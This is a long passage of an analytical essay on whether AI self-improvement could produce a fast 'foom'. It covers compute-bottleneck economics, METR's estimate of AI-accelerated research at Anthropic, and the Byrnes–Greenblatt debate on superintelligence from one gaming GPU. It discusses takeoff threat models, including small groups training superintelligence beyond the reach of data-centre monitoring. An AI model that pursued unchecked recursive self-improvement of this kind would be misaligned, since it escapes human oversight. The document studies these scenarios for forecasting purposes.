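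In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) replace S in the growth law with this function and work out when a fully automated loop on fixed chips would speed up without limit. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, and r (the returns to research) must be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must be above 1, so with equal weights r must be above 2. If σ is below 1, the loop can speed up without limit only if ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any AI.

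Even if σ is 1, accelerating self-improvement is hard to achieve. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give computing a weight of about two thirds. This cuts the effective returns to research to about a third of their value, which is below the 1 needed for acceleration.

### What spending at AI labs reveals

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will use more computing per employee when computing gets cheaper relative to wages, and σ measures how strong this response is. If σ is 1, doubling wages relative to the price of computing doubles the computing per employee. Their estimate of 2.58 implies a sixfold increase, which would make labour and computing strong substitutes.

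They then re-estimated σ on the assumption that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, so they divided research computing by the computing used in a frontier run. This gave a σ of −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a value of 0 would make labour and frontier-sized experiments perfect complements.

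Both results come from the same history, in which labs spent a shrinking share of their research money on wages and a growing share on computing. Raw computing became much cheaper, which suggests that labs were using it to replace researchers. But frontier models grew so quickly that the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, labs spent a larger share on computing even as it became more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

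The data cannot show which reading is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, which was OpenAI's ratio in 2024 according to a news report. This assumption makes the number of possible frontier experiments constant, although that number is one of the two inputs they wanted to study. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year, which implies a ratio 27 times as high, though the two sources may define training differently. A constant error in the ratio would matter little, but both estimates could be badly distorted if the true ratio changed over time.

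The other data are also weak, because there are only 27 observations, the staff counts include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. One result counts against the high estimate. If raw computing were the right measure, adding the size of frontier runs to the calculation should have left σ about the same, but it fell from 2.58 to roughly zero.

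### Davidson's case that the bottleneck is weak

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that limited computing power would probably not stop an acceleration until its late stages. Critics had used a σ of 0.7, taken from American manufacturing, which would limit AI progress to five or six times its present speed no matter how many AI researchers were added. Davidson thinks a limit below ten times is implausible. Unlimited AI labour could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, test ideas on smaller models and tune every part of the software, and most of these methods have no equivalent in a factory.

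Davidson also doubts that the manufacturing figure applies to such large changes. Such estimates typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while in an automated lab it might change by many factors of ten. They also mostly cover short periods, before firms have reorganised around the new mix of inputs. Long-run estimates are closer to 1, and fast AI researchers might reorganise a lab in weeks. Finally, the estimates measure the effect of adding more workers, not smarter ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company instead of the median one.

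His most important reply is that research depends on experiments rather than on computing power itself, and better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Doubling both inputs doubles F whatever σ is, so the bottleneck disappears and the loop speeds up whenever r is above 1.

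This works only if the experiments can stay at a fixed level of ability. If they have to keep up with the frontier, better algorithms don't help, because they improve the frontier run by the same factor as the experiments. Davidson answers that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell, as training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. This is good evidence against σ being 0 for frontier-sized experiments. But total computing and the number of researchers both grew enormously over the same period, so it doesn't show what happens when the supply of chips stays fixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that most efficiency gains appeared only in large runs, which suggests that the outcome with a fixed supply could be much worse.

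Davidson's best guess for σ is between about 0.83 and 1. The exact value matters little at first, since a hundredfold rise in labour multiplies output by 6 at the low end of that range and by 10 at the high end. After a millionfold rise, the multipliers are 24 and 1,000. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective training computing at least 100,000-fold in under a year. That would be about 17 doublings, enough for a foom, but his estimate is for a leading lab that has automated its research and already owns a very large number of chips.

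### Two economic models from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for σ because they consider the evidence inconclusive. They instead estimate the strength of the feedback loop by multiplying the returns to research, the rise in research effort from a more capable model, and the rise in capability from better algorithms. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1. They take the first number as 1 and the third as 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, which gives their threshold of about 15 percent more research effort per point. A shortage of experiments, data or human judgement would lower this second number over time and weaken the loop.

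They also suggest estimating the gain in research effort from spending. If a lab spends its money well, 1 percent more of an input raises research effort by 1 percent times that input's share of the budget. By older estimates, one extra point on the index has about the same effect as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of the model. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers gives the gain in effort per point. Even at 30 percent, the share would have to be about half for the gain to reach 15 percent. No lab publishes this share, but it is rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

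The model allows for a successful company to ease its own bottleneck by spending the revenue from capable AI models on chips and data. It also allows for the possibility that progress may accelerate only in narrow skills, such as optimizing code, while broader abilities that depend on other data lag behind. A small loop could then speed up on its own benchmark without coming near a foom.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating AI labour as a single quantity, because that would imply that enough first-year computer science students could replace the best AI researcher in the world. Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the output per unit of computing on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people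 limit overall progress, while improving only capability leaves a fixed number of AI researchers to cover more tasks.

Suppose human researchers alone produce 1 unit of research. Here σ measures how well one research task can replace another. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks raises output to at most 5.9 units. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit is about 370 units.

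To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given how task lengths are distributed, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. The efficiency estimate is based mainly on the decline in the computing power that open-weight models need to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Each result is a return like r, and both must be above 1.

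| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both at once | | | 49% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The efficiency result is especially sensitive to its inputs. It divides efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year by research staff growth of about 2.4-fold. If research inputs grew threefold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume when they include computing, the result would be 0.84 and progress would slow. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

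The model also counts only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out computing power for experiments, so its 49 percent result doesn't account for the bottleneck that Davidson and his critics disagree about. On the other hand, the model may understate what very capable AI could do, because it treats better-than-human research judgement only as a gain in efficiency.

### Lambert's case for friction

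Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, expects AI to speed up AI research without causing a fast takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an Interconnects post he wrote soon after Karpathy released autoresearch, he argues that friction reduces the gain from each round of self-improvement, so progress will look more linear than exponential.

His main reason is that agents are good at improving one score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. He says most of the difficulty in post-training is getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance without damaging the model's other skills. Qwen3.8-27B's modification of itself fits this well, since it got better at factual questions and worse at computing tasks. Athanor is evidence against his view, since its agents improved one model at six kinds of task.

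Lambert also expects little from running thousands of agents at once. Copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas, as Athanor's four agents did when they all picked the same main dataset within an hour. People also have to direct the agents. A researcher may find useful work for 3 or 4 agents, and a few researchers could manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 good tasks a day. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If 5 percent of a project must be done one step at a time, unlimited help with everything else makes the project at most 20 times as fast.

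METR's tests on the nanoGPT speedrun fit this view, since Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents' progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

The last friction is organisational. People in a company compete for chips, and its leaders will not hand billions of dollars' worth of them to an isolated loop. A lone researcher with one GPU has neither problem, and directing four agents is easier than directing 10,000. A basement project therefore loses less to this friction, but it depends more on agents that improve a single score, because it has few people to notice what the score doesn't measure.

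### What each value of σ means for a small group

A small group has little labour and little computing power, but it can run many full-sized experiments if it studies tiny models. Karpathy's loop trains its target model from scratch in five minutes, so one GPU could run about 100,000 full-sized experiments a year. By contrast, under the assumption in Whitfill and Wu's data, a frontier lab's research computing for a year would cover only a third of one frontier-sized run. Even with σ near 0, a better agent could get more out of the small group's experiments.

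The advantage disappears as the target model grows. Pre-training a 4-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take 32 H100s about 11 months. A group with that hardware could test its ideas at full scale only about once a year, and if σ is near 0, no number of agents, however capable, would make up for the wait. The group could keep testing on tiny models and extrapolate, but it could easily miss methods that help only at large scale.

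Davidson's argument about experiments needing less compute applies to a small loop if each run trains a model to a fixed level of ability, because every gain in efficiency then shortens the runs and allows more of them. Karpathy's loop instead fixes the length of each run, so a better training method lowers the loss but does not allow more experiments.

If σ is high, a group can replace missing experiments with more thinking, but it still needs a source of that thinking. The table compares a group with 32 H100s to a lab with all of Colossus 2, which has about 46,000 times as much computing power. It uses the same equal-weight formula and gives the group's research output as a share of the lab's.

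| σ | Group has as much AI labour as the lab | Group has 1/46,000 of the lab's labour |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.002% | 0.002% |
| 0.5 | 0.004% | 0.002% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.002% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.002% |

With σ at 2 and as much labour as the lab, the group would produce a quarter of the lab's research with almost none of its computing power. But AI labour also runs on chips. If the group runs an open-weight model on its own cluster, its labour and its experiments are both limited to roughly the same tiny fraction of the lab's, and σ makes no difference. If it rents a commercial model, it has to pay for as much AI labour as the lab uses. A high σ therefore makes a foom on fixed hardware more plausible, but mostly for organisations that already have the lab's level of computing power.

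Small loops have so far spent little on their AI researchers. Opus 5.5 accounted for only 9 percent of the Athanor campaign's cost. Cunningham and colleagues' spending method implies that an extra point on the capabilities index would raise that campaign's research effort by less than 3 percent, but acceleration requires 15 percent. The method assumes that the campaign's budget was split sensibly, which nobody has tested.

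In Tadepalli's model, the ceiling on research depends on people doing the tasks that AI cannot. If an unattended loop leaves those tasks undone and σ is below 1, output is zero. Existing loops avoid this because people do the tasks in advance, when they choose the problem and design a score that the agent cannot cheat. That works as long as the loop stays on the same problem, but a foom would require it to move on to many others.

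### What large budgets have brought

The best evidence on acceleration inside a large company comes from an outside study by METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, staff and computing. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

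METR's main estimate is that Anthropic has been improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

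METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computing does not explain the change. If the 1.9 figure and the 80 percent are both right, AI help alone has raised the pace by about 70 percent. METR also saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This is evidence against Lambert's prediction of roughly linear progress, at least so far and on tasks with clear answers. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), adds that models from July may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

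Progress may not speed up as much as code output does. Anthropic's staff merged about eight times as much code a day in spring 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher there achieves, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, the estimate does not show what would happen on fixed hardware, because Anthropic could keep adding chips while its agents improved.

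OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46 percent of the tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex tasks in writing code to run models. An agent that completes about half of its two-to-four-hour tasks is very useful to someone who can check its work, but an unattended loop has to detect the failures itself.

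The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That would rent 23 H100s around the clock at Runpod's price, and five days of it would cover the cost of the whole Athanor campaign. Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. At that rate, one researcher's use would match a month's rent on a 32-GPU cluster in less than five days. OpenAI pays less than list price to run its own models, so its advantage over a customer is even larger.

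### Whether a small loop could overtake a large one

Suppose a small group and a large lab run the same closed loop, and the lab starts with better software. Because of diminishing returns, the lab may improve by a smaller percentage each month, so the group could narrow the gap. But to overtake the lab, the group would first have to match its software. Both would then find further improvements equally hard, and the lab would move ahead again because it has far more chips to run researchers and experiments on. Under the growth law, the group can therefore never pass the lab, even if r is above 1 and both are accelerating.

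The lab's lead in speed is smaller than its lead in chips, because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.8, 46,000 times the chips make progress about 5,400 times as fast at the same level of software. A doubling that took Colossus 2 a week would take the 32 H100s about a century. If the lab gave the loop only 1 percent of its chips, the group would need more than two and a half years to match a week of the lab's progress.

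A group could make up the difference with a better method, but that method would need to be about 5,400 times as productive as the lab's at λ = 0.8, or about 200 times as productive at λ = 0.5, where extra chips help much less. The group would also have to keep the lab from copying the method, which would be hard. Larger developers adopted Muon from the nanoGPT speedrun, for example.

The lab could also choose not to run the loop, because of its own safety rules, a government order or a decision to pursue another project. A group with the same method would then not have to race the lab, but it would still have only its own chips. If the lab's first doubling would have taken a week, the group's would take longer than a human lifetime. If the lab changed its mind, it could start from everything the group had published. Many thousands of small groups trying different ideas are much more likely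 to include one that finds an important method first than any single group is to find it. But finding it first would start a foom in a basement only if the method needed so little computing that the lab's extra chips no longer mattered.

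## Byrnes's argument for superintelligence on one gaming GPU

Byrnes expects someone to find a method of that kind. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), he argues that a small group could train a human-level AI from scratch on about one gaming GPU and reach superintelligence soon afterwards. People would write the algorithm, and it would be good enough for capabilities to rise quickly without recursive self-improvement. Results from unattended loops built on language models are therefore only indirect evidence for or against his argument.

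### From the brain to a sudden rise

Byrnes starts from the fact that groups of people can write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no outside help, which AI could not do as of 2025. He reasons that some algorithm must therefore be able to do this, and that it runs in the human brain. He attributes most of the ability to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which has about 100 million similar units and starts life more or less random. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change them after the human and chimpanzee lines split. Yet people with the same brain design later developed farming, science and rockets. Yudkowsky made much the same comparison in 2008. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers have not found and that language models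 lack.

The missing algorithm would not learn by imitating text. A language model that repeatedly sees one phrase follow another learns to produce the same sequence, while a person who hears something puzzling asks what it means. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with a new sign language. Byrnes does not think a language model trained without grammatical text would ever create a grammatical language.

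Byrnes expects a model that imitates people to gain human knowledge quickly but to get little beyond it. An AI that starts from nothing has to work its way up to human understanding, and he sees no reason for it to stop there. He compares it to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but it then needed very little more to become far better than that.

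He therefore guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of research separate the first impressive AI of this type from superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, puts millions of person-years in the same gap. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, so in calendar time Byrnes's range runs from two years down to almost nothing. The gap would be shortest if a single training run started out unremarkable and ended beyond human ability. Only the faster part of the range is a foom. The estimate leaves out the years of obscure research needed before the approach does anything impressive, and he thinks that research will be most of the work.

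In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed of an AI's rise as the effort put into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. People who expect a fast rise from language models mostly think that improvement is hard and getting harder, but that effort will grow even faster once AI does the research. Byrnes thinks that with the right algorithm, improvement would be so easy that ordinary human effort would be enough for a fast rise, so S in the growth law could stay constant. An AI that does excellent AI research would appear only near the end, when it would further speed up an already fast rise.

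Byrnes also expects cheap training to let tens of thousands of groups around the world train a superintelligence once the method is known, so governments that monitored every large data centre would miss most of them. Developers would not need early sales to pay for chips, and he thinks superintelligence will probably arrive before anyone sells a weaker version. In 2025 he guessed that the new approach was 5 to 25 years away.

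### The computing in a human lifetime

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) estimates how much the brain computes and compares that with a gaming GPU. It starts with about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, each crossed by a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second. If each crossing counts as one arithmetic operation, the brain does 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second, and an RTX 4090 does 8.3 × 10¹³. Byrnes gives a 75 percent chance that one such card can run an AI with von Neumann's scientific ability at human speed, assuming developers have had about three years to make the software efficient.

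Byrnes thinks the true requirement is lower, perhaps by a factor of 100, because a program has to reproduce what the neurons compute, not the neurons themselves. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but it would need orders of magnitude more steps to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. The analogy is reasonable, but Byrnes says he gives no justification for the factor of 100.

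Raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of that engineer's work. Byrnes cites an extrapolation from language models that puts the ratio of training to one year of work at several hundred million. If the human ratio holds for the new algorithm, anyone who can run such an AI can also train one.

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has studied neuroscience and GPU programming, arrives at much larger totals. Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) puts a 30-year human "training run" at 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. The low figure is 10¹⁴ operations a second for about a billion seconds. The high figure includes extra operations because only some synapses are active at any moment, while a GPU works best when it multiplies whole blocks of numbers, including those that do not matter. The follow-up, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023),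 raises the range to between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ for training on GPUs, because they calculate about 1,000 times faster than they can fetch data from memory.

The table shows how long each total would take, again assuming that an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The first row applies Byrnes's factor of 100 to a brain that does 10¹⁴ operations a second for 20 years. The second uses his remark that the new approach would need a thousandth of the computing used to train language models in 2022, when training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

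| Estimate | Operations | One chip at 10¹⁴ a second | 32 H100s | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, with the factor of 100 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 73 days | 14 hours | 1 second |
| Byrnes, a thousandth of GPT-4 | 2 × 10²² | 6 years | 18 days | 34 seconds |
| Cannell, low | 10²³ | 32 years | 90 days | 3 minutes |
| Cannell, high | 10²⁵ | 3,200 years | 25 years | 5 hours |
| Cannell, high, with GPU memory limits | 10²⁶ | 32,000 years | 250 years | 2 days |

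A single gaming card finishes within a few months only in the first row, which depends entirely on the factor that Byrnes does not justify. In the second row it takes six years, longer than the "many months" he suggests for one card. But he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which would take about 58 days in that row.

Byrnes predicts that developers will be able to train such an AI from "birth" to adult ability in a couple of weeks. A computer can run the algorithm faster than neurons fire, and many copies can gather experience in parallel and pool what they learn. Training could also skip some of the time that people waste. He assumes a total speed-up of more than 100-fold, though fitting 20 years into two weeks would require about 520-fold. Running copies in parallel shortens training but does not reduce the number of operations, so it does not help someone whose only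 chip is already fully used.

Memory could also be a problem. Byrnes at first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes, which would fit in the 16 gigabytes he assumed for the machine. In 2024 he raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized 9,000 books. An AI close to the new limit would no longer fit, but Byrnes kept his odds the same. Cannell had told him that training would take something like 1,000 GPUs because of memory rather than arithmetic.

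The brain is better evidence that a system can learn from little data than that it can learn with little computing. Cannell estimates that a person takes in the equivalent of about 10 billion tokens in a lifetime, and GPT-4 may have trained on 1,000 times as many. But he points out that roughly the same amount of computing can train a brain-sized model on one lifetime of data or a model a hundredth of that size on far more. People may need less data simply because their brains are so large. If so, copying the brain's algorithm would reduce the data needed for training but require about as much computing as now.

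A start-up has much better prospects than the owner of a gaming card. On Cannell's lowest figure, 32 H100s could finish a run in three months for about $333,000 at Runpod's cluster price. That amount pays for only one run, with an algorithm that already works. A group still looking for the algorithm would have to learn most of what it needed from much smaller tests.

### Greenblatt's 3 percent

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of a basement foom at about 3 percent in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He meant a scenario in which a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. The estimate excludes worlds where other developers are deliberately holding back for a long time, for example because of regulation.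 Greenblatt said he might go a little higher in a formal forecast, out of deference to people who find the scenario more likely.

Byrnes's claim is broader. A rise that took eight months on 20 H100s would fit his argument but would not count toward the 3 percent, so the two men disagree less than that figure suggests.

Greenblatt's main reason for doubt is that a bad version of a technology usually comes before a good one. Early versions of a new algorithm would use computing power inefficiently, so whoever had the largest cluster would get useful results first. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone with a much bigger cluster will train a system that automates large parts of AI research. In his example, an algorithm needs 1,000 times the computation a human brain does in a lifetime to match top experts. If a lifetime takes 10²³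 operations, the algorithm needs 10²⁶. Colossus 2 could do that in two days, while 32 H100s would take about 250 years. Software efficiency would have to double ten times to eliminate the thousandfold difference, and the large developer would have the system's help in finding those improvements.

Byrnes had answered a similar point in 2023. He argued that researchers run far more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones, and that a university group with a much better algorithm might bring it to human level on its existing machines before adapting it to thousands of chips. That could happen, but he also says that the people likely to discover the algorithm publish their papers and code openly, so the group's head start would depend on large developers not noticing. They might well overlook the work if it looks as unimportant as he expects.

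The dispute therefore depends largely on how suddenly the algorithm becomes useful. One commenter argued that evolution works in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have helped when it first appeared, and developers who had found half the parts would have a weaker but working AI. Another replied that someone who copies a finished steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. Byrnes accepts that partial versions may work, but he thinks they would do nothing that language models don't already do better. His position is hard to refute, but it leaves the size of the remaining step as a guess. If the brain relies on 20 separate tricks, the last few could take as long to find as the earlier ones.

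Byrnes and Greenblatt also draw different lessons from Go. AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to slightly above the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run. Greenblatt replies that the fields of computer chess and Go took many years to cross the human range. He estimates that going from a skilled human to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much computing. AlphaZero also fits the basement scenario poorly, since Cannell notes that it trained on 5,000 of Google's AI chips.

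Greenblatt's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Redwood Research, 2025) offers a way to quantify that range. Effective compute counts better software as if it were more chips. Greenblatt estimates that ten times as much of it raises an AI by about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability within a profession. In a field of two million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median, so closing that gap at this rate takes about 15,000 times as much effective compute. But Greenblatt says he can easily imagine the gain rising to between four and six standard deviations once AI reaches human level. At five standard deviations, closing the gap takes only ten times as much effective compute, equivalent to going from 3 H100s to 30.

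He gives considerably better odds to a big jump in algorithms that could happen anywhere, including inside a large lab. Such a jump would be worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress, or perhaps a 400-fold gain in effective compute. He put the probability at about 10 percent before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20 percent at any time before AI far exceeds human ability. He thus takes hidden algorithms fairly seriously, but doubts that a small team would get the full benefit before anyone else.

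The enormous investment in AI has made Greenblatt somewhat more doubtful of the basement scenario, which gave no reason to expect such investment. He treats it as modest evidence, about two to one against the scenario, enough to lower a probability of 50% to about 33%.

### The Riemann hypothesis and other hidden answers

One objection is that a far better learning algorithm would be worth a fortune, so we might expect someone to have found it already. Byrnes concedes that sudden, valuable breakthroughs that people could have made years earlier are rare, but he gives examples, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that carried a million-dollar prize. He writes that companies might have spent billions of dollars on it and still not solved it, and that the proof could be simple despite being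 hard to find.

A proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, 17 months after Byrnes wrote. This supports his view that valuable answers can go undiscovered for a long time, since nobody had found a proof in 167 years despite the fame and money on offer. But it also suggests that such answers may not go undiscovered much longer. If AI can help settle problems that defeated generations of mathematicians, it might also find a better learning algorithm, and the developers with the most AI labour would have the best chance of finding it.

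In 2025, Byrnes considered whether AI agents would discover the next approach before people did. He expected language models to help researchers as search engines and programming libraries do, without becoming researchers themselves. That prediction looks much weaker now. He added that he might not care who found the algorithm, because his concern is what happens afterwards. But who finds it matters a great deal for the basement scenario, because if discovery depends on how many capable agents someone can run, a small group loses the one advantage Byrnes's argument gave it, which was that coming up with a good idea takes no money.

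He had already changed his view somewhat by February 2026. In Liron's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, he said he would probably have been surprised by how powerful language models had become, and that he no longer says they will "plateau". He still expected them to struggle when new concepts build on other new concepts for months or years. Anything a model works out during a task stays in its context window, the text it can see at one time, and does not enter its weights. He thought a model might invent an important new mathematical concept but could not then spend months developing a field around it.

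How strongly the Riemann proof counts against this depends on what ideas the proof required. Ruthenis, in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, calls AI's results in mathematics "conceptually stale", including the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Ruthenis sees them as counterexamples and similar constructions that take a lot of work but combine known pieces in predictable ways. A proof that the Riemann hypothesis is true is not a counterexample, so this description is at least too narrow. If the proof needed a chain of new concepts, Byrnes's limit on language models is probably wrong, but if it combined existing tools in a way nobody had tried, the limit could still hold, and AI might still be unable to find the algorithm he has in mind.

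Mathematical proofs are also easier to search for than learning algorithms. A computer can check a finished proof directly, while testing a new training method requires training runs, and the benefit may appear only in large ones. Byrnes's algorithm would be especially hard to find by trial and error, because he expects it to look useless until it is nearly complete. A loop like Karpathy's would discard every early piece, since none would improve the score. Agents would have to work out the whole design by reasoning, perhaps from neuroscience. The tests by Prime Intellect and Epoch AI suggest that agents are much worse at inventing training methods than at mathematics.

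Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had found the Navier–Stokes result in 88 hours, which is a century of work for a single agent. In November, according to the mathematician Terence Tao, Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of a version without the outside force used in OpenAI's. Two people with a leading model can evidently compete with a very large search, but both were experts, and one of them worked for the company that makes the model.

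A new learning algorithm might not be so foreign to the large labs either. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the main steps toward today's language models, from neural networks in the 1950s to reasoning before answering in 2024, and argues that human-level AI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning. The later the new approach branches off from that history, the more of their existing chips, software and experience the labs could reuse, and the less time a small group would have before the labs caught up.

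### Evidence that could come early

Byrnes's argument is hard to test in advance because he predicts that the new approach will attract little attention until shortly before superintelligence. He expects there to be no impressive brain-like AI yet, so its absence counts very little against him. Some other findings would be more informative.

The most direct support for Byrnes's argument would be a neuroscience theory of the cortex that led to a program able to learn new skills as flexibly as a young animal does. Developers would then have a design as well as his existence proof. Dozens of theories of what the cortical layers do already exist, but they contradict one another, and Byrnes calls the simulations that come with some of them unimpressive toys with no practical use. If one theory did lead to such a program, he thinks the rest would follow quickly, because developers who got stuck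 could consult the roughly 100,000 papers that already describe the details of the brain.

It would also count in Byrnes's favor if a small model learned a language from roughly as many words as a child hears, using little computing and no pre-trained model. So would an algorithm whose loss falls faster than a transformer's as computation grows. Byrnes cites the different scaling curves of LSTMs and transformers as a precedent, and a small group can measure such a difference on cheap hardware. One commenter pointed out that several newer designs, such as Mamba, match the transformer without clearly beating it, and took this as a sign that scale matters more than design. Another replied that the limit could lie in what all these designs have in common. The results so far fit both explanations, but a design that clearly outperformed the others would favor Byrnes.

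A language model that founded and ran a large company by itself would pass Byrnes's test for general AI and remove much of his reason to expect a different algorithm. A model that spent months building on its own mathematical concepts would do the same. Greenblatt's account would gain support if brain-inspired methods first proved useful in large data centres, as additions to language models, and then improved over several years. If someone found the brain's algorithm but needed 10²⁵ operations to train it, Byrnes would be wrong about the gaming GPU even though he was right about the algorithm.

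Cannell thinks each year of smooth progress without a foom makes a hidden, vastly better design less likely, because researchers have explored more of the possible designs. The size of that effect depends on how much of their research has covered brain-like designs. Most of the money has gone into language models, and Byrnes's range runs to about 2050, so a few more years without a foom should lower the odds only slightly.
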